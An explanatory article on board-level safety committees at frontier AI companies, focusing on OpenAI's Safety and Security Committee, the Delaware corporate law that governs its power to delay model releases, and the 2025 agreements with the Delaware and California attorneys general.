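# Board-level safety and security committees at frontier AI companies and their independence from management

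## What a board safety committee is, and what would let it overrule management

A board safety and security committee is a group of company directors who oversee the dangers of the company's products on behalf of the whole board. Several developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, have set up such a committee or promised one. The best known is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI says can delay the release of a model. The chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member at first but left the committee in September 2024. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI divide the same work differently among directors, executives and staff. Banks and aircraft makers have similar committees that are older.

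Companies usually present board safety committees as a check on management, meaning the chief executive and the executives who report to him or her. A committee's power to stop something the chief executive wants to do depends on company law and the wording of a few internal documents.

### The board and management

Stockholders elect a board of directors, and the board retains officers to run the company from day to day (McIntyre, 2007, *An Overview of the Stockholder's Statutory Right to Corporate Books and Records*). The board appoints the chief executive, sets policy and oversees the officers' work, according to the textbook chapter *Functions And Powers Of Directors*. The law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, gives the board authority over management. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code, a company's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its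 board. The phrase "under the direction of" allows executives to make nearly all the daily decisions.

A board decides by majority vote of the directors present, and more than half of all directors must attend, unless the company's own documents set other thresholds. The chief executive is often a director and so helps supervise his or her own work. Each director has one vote unless the certificate of incorporation (the founding document that a company files with the state) gives some directors more. Directors ordinarily cannot remove one another, because that power belongs to the stockholders. The same rules apply to a nonprofit corporation without stock, with "members" in place of stockholders, unless its certificate provides otherwise. OpenAI's committee is part of the board of one such nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation.

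### Handing power to a committee, and taking it back

Section 141(c) lets a board set up committees of one or more directors. Such a committee may use "all the powers and authority of the board", but only "to the extent provided" in the board's resolution or in the bylaws, the company's standing internal rules. The Delaware Code bars committees from changing the bylaws or approving matters that the statute reserves for a stockholder vote, apart from the election or removal of directors. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141* summarizes this as allowing a board to delegate almost all of its authority.

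Delaware law does not prevent a safety committee from overruling management. If a board resolves that no model leaves the company without the committee's consent, the committee's refusal binds the chief executive just as the full board's would. That authority comes from the resolution or bylaw, not from a press release, so two committees with nearly identical announcements can hold quite different powers.

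The harder problem is how long the committee's power lasts, which some states explicitly leave to the board. Under the New Jersey Revised Statutes (2023), a majority of the entire board may abolish a committee "at its pleasure" and remove a member with or without cause. Minnesota Statutes place most committees under the board's direction and control at all times, except for special litigation committees, which decide whether a company should sue. Section 141(c) of the Delaware law has no such provision, so companies write their own. Law Insider's *Changes of Size and Function Sample Clauses* includes a typical Delaware bylaw that lets the board change a committee's members or functions, or end the committee, at any time.

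Delaware judges have also treated committee appointments as the board's decision. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) considered a contract between an investment bank and its founder, Ken Moelis, that obliged the board to give the founder's nominees a proportionate share of the seats on every committee. He held the clause invalid because the board chooses committee members and a stockholder cannot take over that choice by contract. The law firm Akin Gump reports in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute* (2026) that the higher court overturned his ruling because the plaintiff had sued years too late, and left the merits undecided. Delaware's legislature had meanwhile changed the law in 2024 to let a company restrict its own board by contract with stockholders, within limits.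 This could strengthen or weaken a safety committee, since an investor might obtain a promise that the board will keep the committee, and a founder might obtain a say over who sits on it.

A controlling stockholder can also bypass the board. Conrad Black ran the newspaper company Hollinger International and, through a holding company, controlled 72.8% of its votes. In January 2004 he told the company of a planned sale that broke his agreement with it, and the board responded by giving broad powers to a new committee of every director except Black, his wife and one ally. Black's holding company then rewrote the bylaws to dissolve that committee. The trial court found that the relevant part of section 141(c) did not in itself forbid this, but it struck down the new bylaws because Black had adopted them for an inequitable purpose. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in *Black, et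 al. v. Hollinger, et al* (2005). So a court may protect a committee from an owner acting in bad faith, but the case was extreme, and the company itself brought the suit. An owner who sincerely thought a safety committee too cautious would be much harder to stop.

### Four grades of power

Announcements tend to use the word "oversight" for four different powers. Suppose tests show that a new model is unexpectedly good at breaking into computer networks, and management wants to release it anyway.

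A committee with a right to be briefed learns the test results, before or after the release depending on the terms, and can ask awkward questions. An observer, who may attend board meetings and read board papers but not vote, has only these powers.

A right to recommend also lets the committee urge management or the full board to wait, but management can go ahead anyway. Both of these rights are advisory. They can influence the decision when the directors are respected, or when ignoring their advice would embarrass the company, but the committee doesn't make the decision.

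A committee with the power to delay a release can hold the model back until its concerns are met, even if management objects. This is the level of power that lets a committee overrule management on a particular release, but the same executives still control what the committee hears next time.

The full board ordinarily holds the power to remove the chief executive, since under the Delaware Code officers serve on terms set by the bylaws or the board. The board could delegate that power to a committee. The executive committee of Hollinger's board voted to remove Black as chairman, and the Delaware Supreme Court recounts that later the same day he told the company he intended to go through with the forbidden deal. He still controlled the votes after losing the post, and he pursued the sale until a court stopped him.

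The higher grades do not automatically include the lower ones. For example, a committee may have the formal power to delay an action but no reliable way of learning that the action is planned.

### Committees, councils and independence

Many AI companies also have an internal council, a review body of executives and employees that answers to management. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is one. An internal council may know far more about a model than any director does, and its advice may usually prevail, but the chief executive can overrule it or disband it. Nor can a Delaware board simply lend such a body its own powers, because a board committee there consists of directors only. (Minnesota allows outsiders on board committees.)

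Sitting on a board does not by itself separate a person from management, which is why there is demand for independent directors, who are not executives and have no tie to the company that would sway their judgment. Tests of independence differ. Under the *New York Stock Exchange Listed Company Manual*, a director counts as independent only if the board itself finds that he or she has "no material relationship" with the company. Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook* lists ties that can matter, including consulting, charitable, private and family ties, and ties to senior management. The exchange requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, but exempts those in which one holder has more than half of the votes (NYSE, 2026). Its rules apply only to companies whose shares trade on the exchange.

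Delaware's own test applies to a particular decision. Under section 144 of the Delaware Code, a director is "disinterested" if they have no material interest in the particular transaction and no material relationship with anyone who does. A director can pass the first kind of test and fail this one. Neither test measures whether a director who owes the seat to the chief executive's favor will vote against the chief executive. Under section 144, nomination by an interested person is not, on its own, evidence that a director is not disinterested.

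### The six questions

Six questions bring out what a committee can do in practice.

1. Who appoints and removes the members? If a simple majority of the board does, the committee's power lasts as long as that majority's patience. A bylaw or the certificate of incorporation can demand a larger vote.

2. From whom do they learn, and when? Directors have strong rights to look. The law firm Morris James describes a Delaware director's access to company records, for a purpose connected with the role, as "virtually unfettered". But a director has to know what to ask for. The Delaware Code also protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them, which gives a busy committee little legal reason to look further. (Directors do have a duty to oversee safety, which stockholders have invoked against Boeing's board.)

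3. What can they decide alone, and what happens if they say nothing? Under a veto, silence means that the release goes ahead. Under a rule of prior approval, silence holds it back. Laster thought the distinction immaterial in the Moelis case, and quoted the legal scholar Stephen Bainbridge: "the power to review is the power to decide". But Moelis was chief executive and chairman, and little could have escaped him. For part-time directors who depend on others for news, the default matters a great deal.

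4. Does their power cover only releases, or also training and internal deployment? A company can train a model and put it to work among its own staff, a practice known as internal deployment, for months without releasing it. A committee with authority over releases alone has no say in that period.

5. Have they their own staff, budget and advisers? American law already answers this for audit committees, which watch over a listed company's accounts. Under the U.S. Code, an audit committee may hire its own lawyers and advisers, and the company must pay what the committee determines to be appropriate. The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* also requires a procedure for complaints about the accounts, and the statute lets employees complain anonymously. A safety committee has such things only if its company grants them.

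6. Can anyone outside enforce the arrangement? OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies with a stated public purpose, and the label suggests that the public has some claim on them. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, directors must balance profit against that purpose, but they owe no duty on that account to the people whom the purpose is meant to benefit. Only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance, or, in a listed company, with shares worth $2 million if that is less. At an unlisted company worth $100 billion, 2% comes to $2 billion. Other outsiders need a contract, a statute or an agreement with a public authority to stand on.

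### An invented committee

A hypothetical company has eleven directors: the chief executive, five members of a safety committee who are independent by any test, and five others. On paper, the board's resolution lets the committee delay the public release of any model by written notice until its members are satisfied that the model is safe.

Suppose management schedules a model release for Thursday. On Monday the committee receives a four-page summary of the safety tests, written by executives. The committee has no staff who could examine the tests themselves. One member is worried and asks for a meeting. Under Delaware's default rules, three of the five members make a quorum, and two votes out of three would carry a motion. Without a meeting, the committee could act only if all five members consented. If it doesn't act by Thursday, the release goes ahead, because the resolution lets the committee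 veto a release but doesn't require its approval.

Suppose they do meet, by telephone, and vote four to one to stop the release. The chief executive has to obey as an officer but, as a director, can ask the board to replace the committee's members. If all eleven directors attend, and the five committee members vote against the change while the other five directors vote for it, the chief executive's vote breaks the tie. Nothing in section 141 bars the chief executive from casting it. The new committee withdraws the notice, and the release goes ahead a few days late. The old members keep their seats on the board.

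The veto still had some value. Without it, the chief executive could have ignored the committee in private. To override it, the chief executive needed five other directors to vote on the record for a release despite a written safety warning, and some of them might have refused. Boards dislike such votes, and the prospect of one may be enough to make management fix the problem. But committee members who expect to lose a vote of the full board may settle for a strongly worded recommendation, which would reduce their power to delay a release to an advisory one without any change to the written rules.

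The result depends on numbers that no announcement would mention. On a board of nine, with the same five on the committee, the chief executive's side has four directors. They can win only if a committee member sides with them or at least two committee members miss the meeting, which would make four votes a majority of the seven present. On the board of eleven, a bylaw requiring two thirds of all directors to alter the committee would raise the votes needed from six to eight, so the chief executive's side would need two of the committee's own members. Stockholders could remove that protection by rewriting the bylaws.

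Other weaknesses would remain even after that reform. The resolution covers only public release, so the company's own engineers could keep using the model while the committee's notice was in force. And if the board replaced the members and a stockholder with 2% of the shares sued, the court would judge the directors by a lenient standard. Directors meet it if their decision was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", in the words of the Delaware Code. The displaced members might argue, as Hollinger's directors did, that the motive was improper. They would have to fund the lawsuit themselves, since their committee had no budget.

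## OpenAI's committee in 2024: first with the chief executive as a member, then without him

On May 28, 2024, OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the full board on "critical safety and security decisions" (OpenAI, 2024). Four directors led it: Bret Taylor, who chaired both the board and the committee; Adam D'Angelo, co-founder and chief executive of Quora; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On September 16, OpenAI announced a smaller committee without Altman and said it would have the authority to delay a release.

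### Four directors and five employees

OpenAI also put five of its own employees on the first committee: Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and the heads of four teams, Matt Knight (security), Lilian Weng (safety systems), Aleksander Madry (preparedness) and John Schulman (alignment science). The company said it would also consult outside experts and named two former cybersecurity officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin. On June 18 it added that Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had commanded U.S. Cyber Command, had joined the board and the committee.

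Altman and the five employees therefore held six of the nine seats, and six of ten once Nakasone joined. OpenAI did not say whether the employees could vote, but this hardly mattered because the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, on which Altman also sat. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, incorrectly reported that Altman would lead the committee, which Taylor chaired. But Morris was right to expect questions about a chief executive helping to oversee his own work.

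The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes and safeguards. It would then give its recommendations to the full board. After the board had considered them, OpenAI would publish an update on the ones it had adopted, as far as safety and security allowed. Outsiders might therefore never learn of a recommendation that the board had turned down. The review did not delay the training of OpenAI's next frontier model, which had already begun.

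Management had its own release procedure at the time, which it had used two weeks earlier for GPT-4o, then the new model in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. In a defense of the testing that appeared in the Sun Journal, an OpenAI representative said he had expected time to be tight and had agreed on a "fallback plan" with company leaders in April. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The Safety Advisory Group, the company's internal council, received a scorecard of risks and advised the same leaders.

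Schulman left OpenAI in August, before the 90 days were up. By then only three of the company's 11 founders remained, according to a TechCrunch count that Fortune (2024) repeated.

### What the earlier directors did not know

Many people inside and outside OpenAI distrusted the company's safety promises when the committee began work. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike had resigned earlier in May. They had led the Superalignment team, which worked on the risks of very powerful models. OpenAI dissolved the team less than ten days before it announced the committee. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products." Goldman (2024) contrasted these departures with the unity of six months before, when hundreds of employees had threatened to quit unless the board took Altman back.

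That board had dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it, and reinstated him within days. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, gave her first long interview about it in a podcast published the day OpenAI announced the new committee. According to Fortune (2024), she said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright. She also said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

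According to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*, Toner also said that Altman often gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, making it "basically impossible" for the directors to know how well those processes worked. OpenAI said it was disappointed that she "continues to revisit these issues".

Some support for the ChatGPT story came two years later, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn to profit. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis was not a neutral witness, because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children.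 But she and Toner agree about what the directors knew, and neither had an obvious reason to make a board she had sat on look ill informed.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI had a formal check on releases before 2024, and the accounts of people who saw it at work explain some of the distrust. This check was the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest partner, that was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies had set up its processes in 2021. They had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one went to the joint body for review before its first release. For each review, staff documented the risks they had found and how they had dealt with them. The models reviewed included GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable.

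Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, said that such protocols rarely seemed to slow anything down. In a New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted in June, he gave the example of a 2022 test in India. Microsoft had quietly tried out a new version of its Bing search engine there that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the joint board's approval. He also said that the joint board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

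Microsoft denied this. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said that the Indian tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. In February 2023, Microsoft had told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models". That is consistent with Shaw's denial for the early tests, but it does not show which model Microsoft was testing two years later.

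Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was his only specific complaint in the article. A later Wall Street Journal account, summarized by Windows Central, repeats his version that Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. Business Today (2025), reporting on a book excerpt, adds that Toner and fellow director Tasha McCauley discovered that Altman had misrepresented safety approvals. These accounts do not settle the dispute over which model ran in India, and Microsoft's denial was specific.

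There is better evidence about the joint board from a case involving a different model. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified for the Musk trial that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo and the reviewing body as the Deployment Safety Board. Murati's account carries weight because she was describing her own conversation under oath and had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023, though she now runs a rival company.

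Altman took the stand a few days later and rebutted the testimony against his leadership (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's change from its charitable origins, so the verdict does not show whose account of the safety review was right.

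If Murati is right, an executive avoided a safety review by saying that it did not apply. An executive could avoid review by a committee of directors in the same way, perhaps more easily, because directors are further from the work than the staff who run a joint review. Moving the decision up to the board helps only if someone tells the directors when one is needed.

### Five areas of recommendations

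OpenAI published the results of the 90-day review in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) and said it was adopting the committee's recommendations, which fell into five areas.

The first recommendation was independent governance. The committee became an "independent Board oversight committee" under Zico Kolter, director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. OpenAI did not mention that Altman and Taylor were leaving, and reporters worked it out from the list of names. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, and Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* both interpreted Altman's removal as a response to concerns about a conflict of interest, but OpenAI gave no reason. Altman had been a member of the committee that proposed a committee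 without him.

The second area was security. OpenAI said it was working to separate information more tightly within the company and add staff to its round-the-clock security teams. It was also considering a center where AI companies could share intelligence about threats. The third area was transparency. OpenAI pointed to its system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and risks, and said it would look for more ways to explain its safety work. The fourth was cooperation with outside organizations. OpenAI promised to explore more independent testing and cited recent agreements with the American and British AI Safety Institutes. It described all of this as work under way or something it intended to do, and gave no dates for completing it.

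The fifth area gave the committee a second formal power, which got much less attention than the power to delay. OpenAI said it would bring its procedures together in a single safety and security framework with "clearly defined success criteria for model launches", and that the committee would approve the framework. OpenAI did not say who would apply the framework to a particular model, though Quartz took the announcement to mean that the committee approves the risk assessments used for launch decisions. By approving the criteria in advance, the committee can still influence many releases without voting on any of them. How much influence it gained would depend on how strict the criteria were and whether management needed its consent to change them later.

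### Who can delay a release

The committee's power to delay a release is based on one sentence from OpenAI. The company wrote that its leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee, "along with the full board", would oversee launches and could hold a model back until any safety concerns "are addressed".

The phrase "along with the full board" can be read in at least three ways. The committee and the board may each have the authority to stop a release alone. ETCentric's *OpenAI Bestows Independent Oversight on Safety Committee* (2024) read it roughly this way, as a privilege of the committee that extends to the board too. Or the two may have to act together, which would let a majority of the board, with Altman voting, block a delay. Or the authority may belong to the board, while the committee advises it. Only under the first reading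 could the committee overrule management without first persuading the other directors, and even then the board could presumably reverse the decision, as in the invented case.

OpenAI did not publish the board's resolution with the announcement, and under Delaware law the resolution or the bylaws would determine which of these readings is correct. A year later, Kolter said in an article in Fortune (2025) that the committee could "request delays of model releases" until the company had taken certain precautions. A request is weaker than an order, although Kolter may have been speaking loosely. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. He also said in the article that the agreements OpenAI made with two states in 2025 largely confirmed authorities the committee already had, so he was presumably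 describing much the same power that OpenAI had announced in 2024.

OpenAI also did not say who judges whether the safety concerns "are addressed". If management does, a delay lasts only until management is satisfied. The committee is briefed on "major model releases", but OpenAI did not define "major". A limited trial run by a partner in one country, which Kokotajlo said had happened in India, might not count as major. The committee's four members could also split two against two, and a motion to delay would then fail under Delaware's default rule.

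The only release that OpenAI mentioned in connection with the committee was o1, a model that works through problems at length before it answers, which the company had released in preview the week before. OpenAI said that the committee had reviewed the model's safety evaluation results and the criteria for judging whether it was fit for launch. Quartz, citing the company, reported that the review took place before the launch. If so, it also took place before OpenAI announced the new committee, and Altman and Taylor may still have been members of the old one. OpenAI did not say what the committee concluded or whether it had asked for any change. The review shows that management submitted a major model to the directors for review, which the earlier board had not always been able to count on, but it does not show that the directors could have stopped the launch.

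### Independent of whom

Several news reports immediately questioned the committee's independence because of its membership. Tech.co's *Sam Altman Leaves OpenAI’s Safety Committee but Accountability Still Questioned* (2024) noted that all the members already sat on OpenAI's board, and the German technology site heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* called the committee "(almost) independent". ETCentric objected that regular board members are paid for their service, while independent overseers generally have no financial tie to the company they oversee.

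The objection about pay is reasonable, though it applies to nearly every company director and to most of the audit committees that stock exchange rules require. The objection about board seats is weaker, because a panel of outsiders, though more independent of OpenAI, could only have given advice under Delaware law.

None of the four directors was an OpenAI executive, but that does not show whether they would stand up to Altman. Three of them had served with him on the first committee over the summer. Seligman and Nakasone had joined the board in 2024, after the failed attempt to remove him. D'Angelo had been a director since 2018 and had seen what followed that attempt, which could have made him wary of Altman or reluctant to confront him. OpenAI called the committee independent without naming any standard of independence that its members had met.

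### The six questions in May and in September

| | May 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | By the board; Altman sits on the board and the committee | By the board; Altman sits on the board only |
| Information | Five senior employees are members | Briefings by company leadership, regular reports before and after release, contact with safety and security staff |
| Decisions | Recommends to the full board | Approves the safety framework; can delay a release "along with the full board" |
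| Scope | Safety and security decisions for all projects and operations | Oversees development and deployment; the power to delay covers releases |
| Means | Outside experts, whom OpenAI retains | No staff, budget or advisers announced |
| Outside enforcement | None announced | None announced |

The committee gained most in decision-making, going from advising to holding some share in a power to delay. But OpenAI announced no protection for the members' seats, such as a supermajority requirement for replacing them. If members used the power against Altman's wishes, they would still have to keep a majority of the board on their side, as with any recommendation the committee made in May.

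The change had a mixed effect on the committee's access to information. The first committee was far too close to management to act as a check on it, but its directors could ask the head of security, a fellow member, what was going wrong. The second committee learned much of what it knew from the company's leaders, whose candor had been the problem in 2023. Its contact with the safety and security teams could make up for that if members could call whom they liked, rather than hearing only from the "representatives" management sent, but OpenAI did not say which was the case. OpenAI also announced no advisers for the new committee, which therefore had no obvious way to check a test result that looked wrong, apart from Kolter's own expertise.

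The committee's strongest power, to delay a model's release, applied to less of OpenAI's work than its earlier advisory role had. In May it could make recommendations about any OpenAI project. In September it could still ask about a model that was in training or in use among OpenAI's staff, but as OpenAI described the power to delay, the committee could use it only once management wanted to release the model.

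OpenAI had made few commitments that outsiders could enforce. In July, Senator Angus King and four colleagues wrote to urge the company to honor its "public promises and mission" on safety, according to Tech.co, but the letter was not binding. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could supervise OpenAI's nonprofit as a charity, but OpenAI made no specific commitments to them about the committee until 2025.

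## The 2025 agreements with Delaware and California that gave the committee legal backing

OpenAI made specific commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, when it wanted to restructure and needed them not to object. In December 2024 it had proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation that would run its own operations, while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and two advocacy groups who had campaigned against the plan, compares that proposal with the final terms. Under the original proposal, the nonprofit would have kept only a minority shareholder's powers over the company, and its safety committee could not have overruled management.

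Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, began reviewing the plan in October 2024. Her office represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Her financial adviser was Moelis & Company, the bank from the 2024 court case about committee seats. She worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, who supervises charities that hold assets in his state. After the two offices pressed OpenAI, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

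OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), dated October 27, and Jennings issued a "statement of no objection" the next day. OpenAI then completed its recapitalization, which changed its ownership structure. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time. The Foundation's special Class N shares also give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. MLex's *OpenAI announces public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC* (2025) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said it had made "several changes" after talking to the two offices and that these changes had made it better.

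### The committee's powers on paper

The committee's authority comes from a resolution of the nonprofit's board, as it did in 2024. Under paragraph 9 of the California memorandum, the committee keeps the powers that the directors granted it by unanimous written consent on September 15, 2024, the day before OpenAI announced that the committee was independent. The memorandum quotes one phrase from that consent, which refers to "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of OpenAI and the companies it controls. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) was still asking OpenAI to release the rest.

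The agreements are clearer than the 2024 announcement about who can stop a release. In 2024, OpenAI said the committee held the power to delay a release "along with the full board". Paragraph 11 of the memorandum omits that phrase and lets the committee itself require mitigation measures (changes that reduce a model's risk) "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The committee can do so even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", so management cannot block a halt by showing that the model passed the company's own tests. The Delaware terms are nearly identical. Both agreements support the reading that the committee can act alone.

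OpenAI Group is a separate corporation, and a committee of the Foundation has no direct authority over its officers. The memorandum therefore provides for a contract between the company and the Foundation that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. An approval right is stronger than a right to halt, because the company would not be able to release a model until the committee approved it. The right must be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the recapitalization, but the memorandum does not describe that practice. OpenAI must give Bonta's office the contract but has not published it.

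The contract may also determine how far the committee's power reaches. The committee oversees "model development and deployment", which is broad enough to include training and internal deployment. But its explicit power to halt covers releases, and a commentary in Fortune (2026) pointed out that the company's articles leave "safety and security decisions" undefined. A committee member who wanted to stop engineers from using an unreleased model would have to rely on the approval right and a broad definition of those decisions.

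### Safety decisions and shareholders' interests

Directors of a public benefit corporation ordinarily balance profit against the public purpose. OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation makes an exception for safety and security, where directors must "consider only the Mission" and may not weigh "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most work, benefits all of humanity. The rule applies to the committee's members and to the company's directors when they deal with safety and security. Not For Private Gain considered it the most important concession the attorneys general obtained, but regretted that it did not extend to lobbying and other decisions where profit and the mission might conflict.

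The rule has two limits. First, it applies to directors, so an executive who schedules a launch or sets up a test is not clearly subject to it, although Altman is when he acts as a director. Second, the mission does not necessarily require caution. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI has suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe. A director who believed that could vote for a risky release without considering money.

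The Foundation itself still has a financial interest in the company. It holds a 26% stake and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. *Not For Private Gain* argued that the warrant rewards speed and might bias the committee's decisions on releases. OpenAI says in *Our structure* that the warrant ties the Foundation's resources to the company's long-term value. These views can both be right. The committee's members are supposed to ignore the value of the stake, but holding back an important model would, at least temporarily, lower the value of the charity they help to run.

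### Kolter's seat, and what he has said

The memorandum requires the committee's chair to be a Foundation director who is not on the company's board. Kolter was to hold the post when the recapitalization closed, but the Foundation did not promise to keep him there. He has "full observation rights" at the company, which let him attend all meetings of its board and the board's committees, but not vote. He also receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are sent about safety and security. These rights let him hear any discussion of safety at the board's meetings, but give him no separate right to information that executives have not shared with the board.

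A few days after the agreements, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee was concerned with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only with threats to human existence (O'Brien, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, 2025). His examples included AI agents that leak data after reading malicious text, the security of model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model), AI help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the effects of chatbots on people's mental health. He declined to say whether the committee had ever held back a release.

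Kolter did answer under oath in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the trial transcript that Not For Private Gain quoted, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also asked for more information or data before its final review on many other occasions, which had delayed the model too. He said nobody had pushed back. In the quoted testimony, he did not identify the models or say how long the delays lasted.

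Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the committee's power is real, although he has the most reason to think so. It also suggests management usually waits for the committee's final review, because a request for more data would not otherwise delay a release. That would make the committee's role closer to prior approval than to a veto. But in both the interview and his testimony, Kolter spoke of the committee making requests, whereas the memorandum allows it to impose requirements. If management has agreed to every request, the committee's ability to enforce a refusal is untested.

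### Nine directors on both boards

The Foundation and the company had almost identical boards from the start. *Our structure* explains that OpenAI wanted "to avoid fragmented governance", so every Foundation director except Kolter would also serve on the company's board. The agreements gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who served only on its board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. In July it had added David Vélez and Robin Vince, two executives from banking and finance, to both boards. By the first anniversary of the deal, the Foundation had 11 directors, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which was published by critics of the restructuring.

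| Directors | Vote on the Foundation's board | Vote on the company's board |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, chief executive | 1 | 1 |
| Bret Taylor (chair), Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Adebayo Ogunlesi, David Vélez, Robin Vince | 5 | 5 |
| Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman, members of the safety committee | 3 | 3 |
| Zico Kolter, chair of the safety committee | 1 | 0 |
| Paul Christiano | 1 | 0 |
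| Total | 11 | 9 |

If the committee halted a release, Altman could ask the Foundation's board to replace the committee's members. Under Delaware's default rules, he would need six of the 11 votes with every director present. If the committee still included the four directors OpenAI named in 2024 (Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman), and they and Christiano voted against him, he would win six to five if the five directors in the second row of the table all voted with him.

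All six also sit on the company's board, so they would have an interest in the release they were voting to allow. If Altman abstained, the other five would fall short unless a committee member joined them or some of the committee's supporters were absent. A quorum is six directors, and if only six were present, four votes would be enough. Kolter and Christiano, the only two directors who do not sit on the company's board with Altman, would need four allies from that board to stop the change.

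The committee was better protected from being replaced before the summer of 2026. In June the Foundation had eight directors, so a full board needed five votes to replace the committee, and only four directors were outside it. The committee's four members could have blocked their own removal by voting together. The appointments of Vélez and Vince raised the number of directors outside the committee to six, a majority of the ten-member board. OpenAI may well have chosen them for reasons unrelated to the committee. Christiano's arrival did not restore the earlier protection, because six is also a majority of 11.

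The agreements would make such a coup harder. The new chair could not be Taylor or any other director of the company, so the six would have to choose Christiano, recruit someone new or persuade one of themselves to give up a seat on the company's board. It would be simpler to keep Kolter as chair and fill the committee with people who would outvote him. The memorandum does not set the committee's size or require members other than the chair to be independent, although it requires independent directors on three committees of the company's board. Under its wording, even Altman could rejoin the safety committee, unless the unpublished 2024 consent forbids it.

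The company's other stockholders have much less influence over the committee. They can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, or three on a board of nine. At the time of the recapitalization, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company, and other investors and employees held 47%. If every share carried one vote, reaching two thirds without the Foundation would have required the votes of Microsoft and about five sixths of the 47%. Even then, a removed director would keep their seats on the Foundation's board and its safety committee.

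Overlap has a benefit, because the three committee members who also vote on the company's board hear what it hears and can object there. But they owe duties to both organizations, and the agreements rely on annual training from the company's chief compliance officer and outside counsel to keep those duties separate. Page Hedley, the former OpenAI employee who helped organize Not For Private Gain, said in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* that near-identical boards significantly undermine the Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss the company's directors. He has a point, since most directors would be voting on their own jobs.

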